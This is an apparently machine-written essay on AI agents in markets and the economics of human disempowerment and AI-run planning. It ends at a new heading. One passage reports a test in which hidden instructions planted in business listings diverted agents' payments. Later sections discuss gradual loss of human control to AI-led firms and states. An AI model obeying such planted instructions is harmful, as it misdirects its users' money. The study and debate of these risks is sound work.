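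With these rules, the bid reaches the asking price only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The chance of that is ½ × ¾ × ¾ = 9/32, so 28 per cent of pairs trade, although 50 per cent would gain from trading. The worthwhile trades that fail are those with the least to gain. The average gain per pair is 9/64, which is 84 per cent of the 1/6 possible if every worthwhile trade took place. For values spread in this way, no other voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better on average.

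A market that captured 84 per cent of the possible gains would still be very useful, and the loss shrinks quickly when many buyers and sellers compete. But the neighbours of a single factory cannot switch to another source of clean air. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when every member of a group can refuse a worthwhile project, the chance of agreeing on it can fall towards zero as the group grows. This is a serious problem for using agents to settle disputes among thousands of people.

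AI could weaken the theorem's assumptions. If an agent could prove that it was reporting its user's true value, less information would stay private. Shahidi and colleagues describe protocols in which both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every permitted question and disclose only the relevant answers. However, they expect shoppers' agents to withhold information to get lower prices. Users who can choose their agent therefore have a reason to pick one that withholds information.

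### Tests of agent markets

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested agents in a simulated market that Microsoft built, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Customers wanted either specific Mexican dishes from a restaurant with features such as outdoor seating, or specific services from a building contractor. Their agents could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and otherwise nothing. The score was this value minus the price paid.

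When the search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through the results. The stronger models still beat a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored everything else the customer wanted.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so they mostly did not search more widely than people do, although wider search is part of the case for using agents.

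The agents also rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food. Some agents were also easy to cheat. Bansal and colleagues planted false credentials, invented reviews and hidden instructions in the businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but the hidden instructions often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

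These models are now at least a year old, and the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o suggests that better models may be harder to cheat. Taking the first offer is a more worrying problem because Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that did it most. The market was also static, so agents could not learn from a bad purchase and businesses had no reputation to lose. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild complains that researchers tend to compare agents with an all-knowing ideal when they should compare them with people. He was on the Microsoft team, and its experiment also had no human shoppers to compare the agents with.

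In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of real people. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its staff and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated in a chat channel for a week without consulting them. The agents listed more than 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The staff then met to hand over the goods.

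The company also ran three parallel versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of these, it randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across all four versions, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

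The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as those that Opus made. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This casts doubt on Krier's expectation that customers will quickly spot bad agents and abandon them. The experiment also gives some support to the worry about equal budgets, since the weaker agents got worse prices even though everyone had the same $100.

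Anthropic was studying its own models and volunteers, and the volunteers had good reason to treat one another decently. Strangers and companies would have more reason to exploit a weak agent. In a larger trial at Edge Esmeralda, a gathering in California, 500 people each had an agent that proposed meetings and made small deals. The Cosmos Institute describes the trial but gives no results. None of these trials tested whether cheap agents change the size of firms or let neighbours do without a regulator.

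### Who makes the market?

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the ordinary economy. They think the world is heading for an unplanned, highly permeable one.

Tomašev and colleagues find this dangerous. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading seems to have helped cause a collapse in American share prices that was too fast for people to react to. Agents that bargain over everything else could cause similar crashes. They therefore want people to design the agent economy deliberately, perhaps with a separate currency to slow the spread of trouble. But permeability results from many people's choices, and no single company or government controls it.

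Some new rules are already appearing piecemeal. When AI made it easy to write a tailored job application, employers received far too many, and the effort put into an application no longer helped to show who was serious. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore some of that barrier, for example by charging people to post. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, now lets their owners charge AI agents for each visit. Cloudflare designed that product, but whether such charges become normal depends on thousands of website owners and the companies whose agents visit their sites.

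A few companies may have much more say than everyone else. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the user brings along from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to visitors and may program to favour its own interests. Rothschild warns that large platforms could keep their customers and most of the gains by making it hard for outside agents to communicate with businesses. If one company writes the rules, supplies the agents and steers the deals, the result is not a spontaneous order by Sternberg's test, because that company is coordinating it.

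Dean Ball doubts that humanity can choose where technology takes it. In an essay quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits, he wrote that “there is no ‘we’ who ‘decides’ questions such as these”. But he thinks individuals can still influence the direction by building tools and persuading others, because nobody has fixed a destination.

Ball went further in an interview that the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025. According to Wiblin's summary, Ball said that AI could change society in ways nobody controls, much as the iPhone led to Uber through events few people could have predicted. He thought AI systems might become a force like “the market”, with incentives that people can model but only partly set. He also forecast that the American state could shrink towards its eighteenth-century form, with people making political decisions and an “automated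 technocracy underneath”. He gave superintelligence an 80 to 90 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, but worried that regulating too early would lock in a bad arrangement.

Ball is right that nobody can vote on the overall outcome. Governments can still decide whether a platform must admit outside agents, or whether a factory's neighbours start with a right to clean air, and those decisions affect which forms of organisation arise afterwards. Ball's record suggests he accepts this. He was the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, and in 2025 he supported SB 53, a California law requiring large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

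## Would people stay in charge if the change were left to competition?

In *The Silent Consensus*, an autumn 2026 essay on OpenAI's website, Dean Ball gives the main objection to leaving the change to competition. If human managers only cause delay, as in his imagined company, a firm that keeps them will lose business to rivals without them. Owners everywhere face the same choice, so people could stop directing the economy even if most would have preferred to keep control. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted in *Being Against Handoverism*, observes that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal.

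Ball does not claim to know what would follow. Machines that valued people highly might share their wealth. A few people might hold extraordinary power while the rest had little, or everyone might lose influence. He also thinks markets could come to serve machines' demands as much as people's.

Hayek's case for grown orders depends on people being able to use such an order for their own purposes. That case would be weaker if AI-run firms did most of the buying, because prices respond to whoever is spending. Prices would still coordinate supply and demand without anyone designing the result, but the result might do very little for people.

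Ball's argument requires AI to beat people who have AI to help them, not just people working alone. Something like this happened in chess, where a person and a computer together could beat the best programs in 2005, but today's programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. Chess is an imperfect comparison for running a company, where the goals are disputed and the results take years to appear.

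### How fast could competition replace human-led firms?

If human-led firms produce 90 per cent of output and AI-led firms produce 10 per cent, AI-led output is one-ninth of human-led output. For the human-led share to fall to 10 per cent, AI-led output has to become nine times human-led output, so the ratio of AI-led to human-led output has to rise by a factor of 81. How long that takes depends on the size of the AI-led firms' advantage.

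If AI-led firms grow 2 per cent faster each quarter, their size relative to other firms rises by a factor of 1.02 each quarter. An 81-fold rise takes ln 81 / ln 1.02, or about 222 quarters (roughly 55 years). With a 10 per cent advantage, it takes 46 quarters, or about 11.5 years.

| Growth advantage of AI-led firms per quarter | Years until human-led firms produce half of output | Years until they produce a tenth |
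|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28 | 55 |
| 5% | 11 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 6 | 11.5 |

The starting share matters less. If human-led firms began with 99 per cent of output, their share would fall to a tenth in about 86 years with the 2 per cent advantage and 18 years with the 10 per cent advantage.

Little would be visible at first. With a 2 per cent advantage, AI-led firms would go from 10 per cent of output to only about 12 per cent in three years. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball said in his Harvard lecture that believers in the silent consensus, if told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, would have predicted much more unemployment than there is. That is good evidence that they overestimated the speed of the change, but weaker evidence about where it ends, because the change also starts slowly in this calculation.

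The calculation assumes that the advantage never changes, that no firm switches from human to AI leadership, and that customers and governments treat both kinds of firm alike. In practice, firms copy successful rivals. If 2 per cent of human-led output also switched to AI leadership each quarter, the human-led share would fall to a tenth in about 17 years instead of 55. But the advantage could shrink, since the surviving human-led firms would tend to be in businesses where people do relatively well.

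The decline might also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that choose how many people and machines to use. In one case, the human share of each firm falls gradually as AI improves. In another, every firm is already either all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can make machine production cheaper and wipe out the human-only firms. An economy could therefore change little for a long time before this happens.

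People might become much richer than today while directing only a small part of the economy. If human-led firms grew by 0.5 per cent a quarter, they would produce three times as much after 55 years, even if their share of the economy had fallen to a tenth.

It may also be hard to tell which firms people lead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. Such a team might win because it is more efficient, even if its work reflects human values less well than the work of people without AI. The calculation would still count the team's firm as human-led.

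### Culture and the state

Ball's argument is mainly about companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also covers culture and government. Its title refers to people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them, with no single seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part.

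Employers have needed workers, who then had wages to spend. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Songs and beliefs have spread only when people repeated them, and a practice that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI could do the work, staff government offices, and write and pass on much of the culture.

Changes in one area could then speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Governments that depend on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to voters, and AI gives them new ways to influence voters' beliefs. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough, since a perfectly obedient system can still put its owner's workers out of a job. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

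Their historical premise is only partly right. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers and treated them terribly, so being needed does not by itself give people power. Many societies also look after people who cannot work, partly because voters think it right. But people who cannot work usually have relatives and fellow citizens whose work the state needs. No society has tested whether the same concern would survive if almost nobody's work were needed.

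Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a closely related problem the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with bad governments. A ruler who can live on oil money has little reason to educate the population or let it prosper. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on companies and governments that come to earn their money from AI instead of from people. They want developers to build tools that make ordinary people more productive, and countries to strengthen their democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

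Ball accepts much of this. In *These Parchment Barriers*, he describes the modern state as the product of long bargaining between rulers, owners and the people. If data centres supplied the state's revenue, the people might have little say in that bargaining, or none.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for free schooling, health care and many government jobs. The Gulf monarchies fit a narrower claim, that a government with its own income can keep its citizens comfortable without giving them much power.

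Even the narrower claim is in dispute. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The institutions a country has when the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. But even an oil state needs people to staff its police and ministries, so a state that had automated both would have less reason to share power than any oil state has had.

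Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more extreme outcome, which he considers a tail risk. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, worries less about AI escaping control than about who will keep the people controlling it in check. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies could then take over energy, logistics and other industries, and become partners of the security services. They could threaten a whole country by cutting off its software. Carvalho notes that this outcome depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading models.

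His other mechanisms do not depend on a few companies staying ahead. Once the rich no longer needed other people's work, they would have a reason to undo public education and no reason to pay for a universal basic income. People might also stop learning difficult skills and have fewer successful people to imitate. He thinks the closest precedent is the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. He gives a milder example in the samurai, whose swordsmanship was no match for conscripts with modern rifles.

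The colonial comparison is hard to use as evidence. Colonised peoples also suffered epidemics, killings and the theft of their land, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage came from losing their skills and beliefs. In the case of the samurai, a government abolished their privileges, and many of them found posts in the new administration.

Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, which could keep one company from dominating but would not stop the process Ball describes. A market with many AI companies might even replace human-led firms faster, because each company would face more pressure to cut delays.

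*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. If AI wears down the economy and the political system, they might collapse before the transfer of influence from people to AI is complete. Such a collapse would interrupt gradual disempowerment, but it would not be a good reason to leave the change to competition.

### Could people still earn a living?

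People could keep some bargaining power if employers still wanted their work. There might be work for people even if AI is better at everything, according to the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo published in 1817. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 200 letters in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer ten letters. Answering a letter takes the AI as long as drafting half a contract, but takes the person only as long as drafting a tenth of one. If employers want both contracts and letters, it makes sense to give the letters to the person.

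But comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. The person's ten letters save one-twentieth of an hour of AI time, so an employer will pay her at most one-twentieth of what an hour of AI costs. She can earn up to $15 if that hour costs $300, but only up to 10 cents if it costs $2. If she needs $10 an hour to live, she can earn enough only while an hour of AI costs at least $200.

The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that computing power will remain limited, so its owners will save it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. This could keep wages up while the limit lasts. But a high price for AI time also gives companies a reason to build more chips and power stations, which would bring the price down. Data centres use land and electricity that people need too, so living costs could rise while wages fell. If AI instead made food and housing extremely cheap, a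 low wage might buy a decent life.

What happened to working horses could happen to human workers. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, but those protections are not part of Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage.

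Carvalho adds that human skills may change. If competition from AI discouraged people from learning, and the person in the example could answer only five letters an hour, the most she could earn would fall by half.

*AI as Normal Technology* is more hopeful about work. It predicts that controlling AI will make up a growing part of people's jobs. That would preserve wages and authority, and it seems plausible wherever someone has to answer for mistakes. But Ball expects competition to remove human supervision once it only causes delay. Those jobs will last only if human supervision remains useful or the law requires it.

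### Would owning the machines be enough?

People who cannot earn enough from wages might live on company profits. AI could run every company while human shareholders collected the dividends and kept the right to replace the management. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations owned by people and run by AI systems. It argues that an owner would be reluctant to let an AI spend the company's assets on goals the owner did not share.

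Owning a company run by AI can give people an income without giving them much control. Owners would have to notice a problem before they could intervene, but most shareholders already know little about the companies they own, and the AI managers would write the reports they relied on. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker agent did not seem to realise that they were getting worse prices. Owners who did notice a problem might still hesitate to intervene, because overruling a better manager costs money.

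The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent, according to Federal Reserve estimates. Someone without shares or work they can sell would have nothing to offer in the easy bargaining that Krier hopes for.

Governments could spread the ownership. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help fill a budget gap. Alaskans could at least vote against him, and he did not win a second term.

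Property rights also last only as long as someone enforces them. Millidge's 2025 essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, cited in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), rejects the argument that people would stay in charge by owning capital. Both sides have some historical support. Many British landowners stayed rich for generations after industry overtook farming, while Russian landowners lost everything within a few months of the 1917 revolution. Shareholders could hope to keep their wealth as the British landowners did, but they could not ensure it if the state did not need their consent.

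### What customers and laws could protect

Customers could keep some human-led firms in business by preferring them. People still watch human chess players, although computers have been stronger for more than twenty years. If customers always spent a fifth of their money on human-led firms, those firms would keep about a fifth of sales to consumers, no matter how much faster their rivals could grow.

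If customers prefer dealing with people, that preference protects visible work better than it protects human control. A diner can see whether a person brings the food, but not whether a person decided to open the restaurant. Customers would need a trustworthy label to know whether a person ran a company, and a firm buying steel would probably not care. Personal service might also become expensive. Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, quotes Ball's suggestion that "perhaps it becomes a luxury to interact with another human being". A luxury trade could employ many people, but most of the economy would be outside it.

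The law can require human involvement. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every company director to be a natural person. Airlines fly with two pilots because regulators require it, even though automation handles most of a typical flight. Rules like these can last for decades when every competitor has to follow them. But they do not guarantee real control, since a human director may approve whatever the AI recommends.

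A country that enforced such rules strictly might also fall behind. If the rules made its economy grow 2 per cent a quarter more slowly than a rival's, its size relative to that rival would halve in less than nine years. Most rules cost far less than that, and rich countries put up with many expensive ones. But the cost of keeping people in charge would rise as AI improved, and so would the temptation to make exceptions. International agreements could reduce the pressure if governments could check that others were complying.

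As a remedy, Ball wants people to use AI to extend their abilities and ask bolder questions, so that each becomes "a man expanded". According to The Harvard Salient, he also wants developers to stop building systems that could cause serious problems. He would pursue this through incentives and agreements between industry and government rather than direct bans, which he fears would drive development underground, as happened in the war on drugs.

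The Salient adds that Ball's plan could mean limiting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The Crimson reports a more conditional statement, that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". In both reports, he does not trust competition alone to keep people in charge. The incentives he proposes would have to be worth more to a company than the advantage of removing its managers, which by his account could be very large.

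Any of these laws may be harder to pass later. *Position* argues that governments should introduce a "token tax", a tax on the use of AI, before they lose the incentive to do so. Governments still depend on workers for revenue and on people to staff their offices, so voters have some means of pressing for such a tax. If voters wait until AI-led companies supply most of the revenue, they will be asking a government to act against the companies that fund it.

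## Could an AGI know and compute enough to plan a society?

If competition would push people aside, a government might try to plan the economy instead. The Soviet Union and its allies did this for decades with poor results, and the collapse of communism discredited central planning for over a generation (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, 2024). AI has revived the idea. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, is among those who expect better technology to make planning work (Conversable Economist, *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible*, 2023). Economists began arguing about what planners would need to know before electronic computers existed.

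### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the "socialist calculation debate" in 1920. Suppose a state has to decide whether to use its steel for railways or hospitals. In a market economy, the builders of both bid for steel, and the price shows what other users would give for it. If the state owns all the steel, railways and hospitals, nobody bids, so steel has no market price. Mises concluded that planners could not tell whether putting steel into a railway added value or destroyed it.

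The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a state could have prices without private owners. People would still choose their jobs and spend their wages in shops. A planning board would announce prices for steel, machine tools and everything else that factories use, and managers would produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. If steel ran short, the board would raise its price, and if steel piled up, the board would cut it. Lange later thought computers could solve the equations directly. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

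Hayek answered in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that nobody has the data to put into the equations. A shipping agent knows which lorries are about to travel half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. They often cannot put such knowledge into words, and it soon goes out of date. Prices let other people benefit from it without learning it. In Hayek's example, which Acemoglu (2023) repeats, when tin becomes scarce, its users only need to know that someone else will now pay more for it, not why. According to Econlib's *Russ and Pete’s Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Mises had also stressed that people lack incentives under socialism, but Hayek thought planning would fail even without that problem.

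A planner therefore has to compute a plan, get people to reveal what they know, and obtain knowledge that doesn't exist until people compete and experiment. AI helps much more with some of these tasks than with others.

### How much computing would a plan take?

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to write a production plan as a linear programme. The planner gives each good a weight and chooses quantities that make the weighted total as large as possible, without using more of any resource than is available. This also gives each resource a "shadow price", which is how much the total would rise if the planner had one more unit of it. So a planner can put a price on steel without anyone buying or selling it, which Mises did not allow for. But the planner must first know every available production method and choose the weights, which is a political decision as well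 as a technical one.

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked how long it would take to solve such a programme for a whole economy. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee he knew of was a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε).

If there are few constraints, the number of steps grows as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of products. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, so a plan for all of them would take about 6 × 10²⁴ steps. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. If there are as many constraints as products, and the plan is computed to within one part in a million, it would take about 40 times as many steps. That would still be within the range of the largest training runs since GPT-4.

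But a plan for 12 million products would leave out transport. A coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the planner has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods, and likewise coats in November and coats in May. If each product came in 1,000 combinations of place and date, *n* would be 12 billion and the number of steps would rise by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. The total would be about 2 × 10³⁵ operations, ten billion times the estimate for GPT-4.

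But this formula gives an upper limit for the hardest possible case, and real problems are much easier. Shalizi himself reports that commercial software could solve problems with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. A desktop of the time could do perhaps 10¹¹ operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹³ in three minutes, which is some 300 billion times fewer than the formula gives.

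He then generously cut the few minutes to one second and multiplied by 3 × 10¹⁰, which gave 1,000 years on a single desktop for the plan with 12 billion variables. The fastest supercomputers are now more than ten million times as fast as that desktop. Even starting from three minutes instead of one second, such a machine would need about a week if the work divided perfectly among its processors. In practice it would take longer because the work would not divide perfectly, but the task no longer looks hopeless.

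Real problems are easier mainly because they are sparse. A shirt takes cloth, thread and buttons but no tractors, so nearly every entry in the table of inputs is zero, and software can skip the zeros. Theoretical methods have also improved. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published one whose steps grow roughly as *n*^2.37, so that 1,000 times as many goods take about 13 million times as many steps instead of 30 billion, though it is too cumbersome for practical use. Accepting an approximate answer helps very little in Shalizi's formula, because the permitted error enters only through its logarithm. It helps more with newer solvers such as Google's PDLP, which improve a rough answer in many quick passes and can stop early.

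Planners can reduce the computation far more by solving an easier problem. If they already know what consumers should get, and there is only one way to make each good, they only have to work out the total output needed of each good. Suppose making a unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity, making a unit of electricity takes a tenth of a unit of steel, and consumers are to get 100 units of each. Producing those amounts uses 10 units of steel and 50 of electricity, so the planner raises the targets to 110 and 150. The higher targets require more inputs, so the planner raises them again to 115 and 155, and after a few more rounds they settle near 116 and 158.

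With 12 billion goods and 100 inputs for each, a round takes about 2.4 × 10¹² operations. If every round cuts the remaining error nearly in half, two dozen rounds bring it below one part in a million, for a total of about 6 × 10¹³ operations. A desktop could do that in about ten minutes, though it could not hold the table in memory. Samothrakis (2020) reports in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* that planning for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 consumer goods in roughly this way would be trivial on ordinary hardware.

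Fixed costs are harder to plan for. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, so the planner has to decide whether to run it at all. A hundred such yes-or-no decisions have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and no known method is sure to find the best one quickly. Airlines use good answers that may not be the best. Shalizi notes that fixed costs also undermine the proofs that markets are efficient. A planner with modern computers could probably calculate a decent plan from good data.

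### What happened to Cybersyn and OGAS

Two governments considered running an economy by computer network long before AI was capable, and politics stopped both projects. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer in 1971 to help it run the firms it was nationalising. His Project Cybersyn linked factories to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages. Factories reported figures such as output and absenteeism, and a computer flagged abnormal ones. It alerted the factory first, and higher officials only if the problem continued. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and to direct the trucks they still had. The project ended after General Pinochet's coup in September 1973. Most of it was incomplete, and nobody had tried to use it to calculate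 a plan for the whole economy.

The Soviet project was much more ambitious. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who ran a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network, later known by its Russian initials as OGAS, to manage the planned economy. Cosmos Institute reports that the CIA set up a special task force in response. According to Benjamin Peters's history, *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), ministries fought over who would control the network, and the finance minister opposed it. In 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full scheme. Ministries instead built separate computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

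Faster computers would not have saved Allende, reconciled the Soviet ministries, or made Soviet data reliable. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post about books on Soviet planning, quotes a researcher who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data.

### Would people tell the planner the truth?

Soviet managers had good reason to hide how much their factories could make, because planners would raise the target of any factory that did well. In the 1970s the government tried a bonus scheme meant to reward honest managers, which the American economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1976. Suppose the planners suggest a target of 100 tons to a manager whose factory can make 120. She may change the target, and she gets 2 roubles for each ton she adds. She then gets 1 rouble for each ton she makes above her own target and loses 3 for each ton she falls short.

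If she honestly sets the target at 120, she earns 40 roubles. If she leaves it at 100 and makes 120, she earns 20. If she sets it at 140 but makes only 120, she gains 80 and loses 60, which also leaves her with 20. So over a single year, she earns the most by being honest. But if the planners start from 120 the following year, she has to make 20 tons more than before for no bonus. She might do better to make only 100 and keep the spare capacity secret.

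AI could weaken this incentive to lie. Sensors could measure how hard the machines are running. An AI planner might also prove that its rules prevent it from raising the target later, which no Soviet ministry could credibly promise. If AGI also ran the factories, the AI managers might have no bonuses or careers to protect. That would remove much of the problem inside factories, provided those managers shared the planner's aims.

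The planner would still need to know what people want. Most people would ask for a bigger flat if flats were free. Lange proposed letting people spend their incomes in shops, which shows what they will give up to get something. Samothrakis would have citizens report their needs every day, and assumes that everyone involved in the plan has an interest in cooperating. He thinks most people have similar priorities for food, shelter, electricity and health care, and that these change slowly enough to forecast. He would plan only such necessities and leave the rest to the market. This is much easier than planning everything, since people eat roughly the same amount of bread each month.

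Honest people can also fail to report something because they don't realise that it matters. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) describes a programmer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after users delete it. The programmer sees this as a technical compromise, and it doesn't occur to anyone that it affects privacy. A planner who asked this programmer about privacy risks might get a sincere answer that left out the delay, but an AI that could read the code would not have to ask.

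### Can AI collect local knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) makes the best economic case that AI favours central control. It models a headquarters and its local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Because no contract can cover everything, each side decides how much effort to put in before it knows its share of the profits. Owning a café strengthens a manager's position when she and headquarters divide the profits, so it gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If only she can have that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café without her, and it is more efficient for her to own it, which matches Hayek's conclusion.

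The result can change if AI picks up what she knows from sales records and other data. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge, and coordinate all the cafés. Let *N* be the number of cafés and *K* the number that headquarters can keep track of. Let λ be how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her café with others, and α the share of its uncoordinated value that she could get on her own. Central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

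λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 10 cafés, the condition requires coordination to make effort 12 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, coordination only has to make effort about 1.2 times as valuable.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to signs that this is already happening. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, a chain of cookie shops, used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its head office decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent today. Most of that growth came before modern AI, so it shows what information technology in general can do.

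Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that the same technology could have the opposite effect. A franchise's headquarters holds much of its unwritten knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner who could get that expertise from AI might not need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outwards, but they expect centralization to prevail wherever coordination matters enough. Nobody has measured λ and α across an economy, so the model doesn't show how common such cases are.

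Even where central decisions work better than local ones, the centre needs someone to keep its knowledge up to date. Sales records show that customers bought less soup last week, but they may not show that a new office is opening across the road unless somebody notices and records it. A manager who expects headquarters to take over whatever she learns has less reason to look. The Harvard and Stanford paper recognises that centralisation could discourage people from acquiring skills, and it expects human advantages in rare situations to shrink as AI improves. Cameras and robots could gather some of the local information, so this objection also weakens with better AI.

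Thinking Machines, an American AI company, agrees with Hayek. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026), the company wrote in July 2026 that planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and held by the people who acquired it through their work, not because of "insufficient intelligence". The company sells a service for adapting AI models to customers' own data, so the argument also suits its business.

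### Do large firms prove that planning works?

In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) argues that AI does not make central planning viable for countries or firms, because it does not solve the knowledge problem. His claim about firms is hard to reconcile with companies like Walmart, which Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) already plan on the scale of a national economy. They conclude that a democratic state could do it too. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars with a telescope that showed firms in green and market dealings in red. The visitor would see large green areas joined by red lines in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

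But firms plan with prices they don't have to calculate. When Walmart decides whether to buy another lorry or hire another driver, it can look up what each costs, and those costs reflect what other companies would pay. A planner for the whole economy would have to rely on shadow prices, which it would calculate itself and which are only as good as its data. Firms also have a fairly simple goal, profit, and a firm that plans badly eventually loses its customers to competitors. Sears, once the largest American retailer, filed for bankruptcy in 2018. Its shoppers had plenty of other places to go by then, which would not be true of people living under a single national planner that made the same mistakes.

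Large firms therefore show that central planning can work on a very large scale when there are markets outside it, but not that it would work without those markets. A government that planned electricity, housing or basic food while leaving most other prices to the market would be closer to Walmart's position than to the Soviet Union's.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

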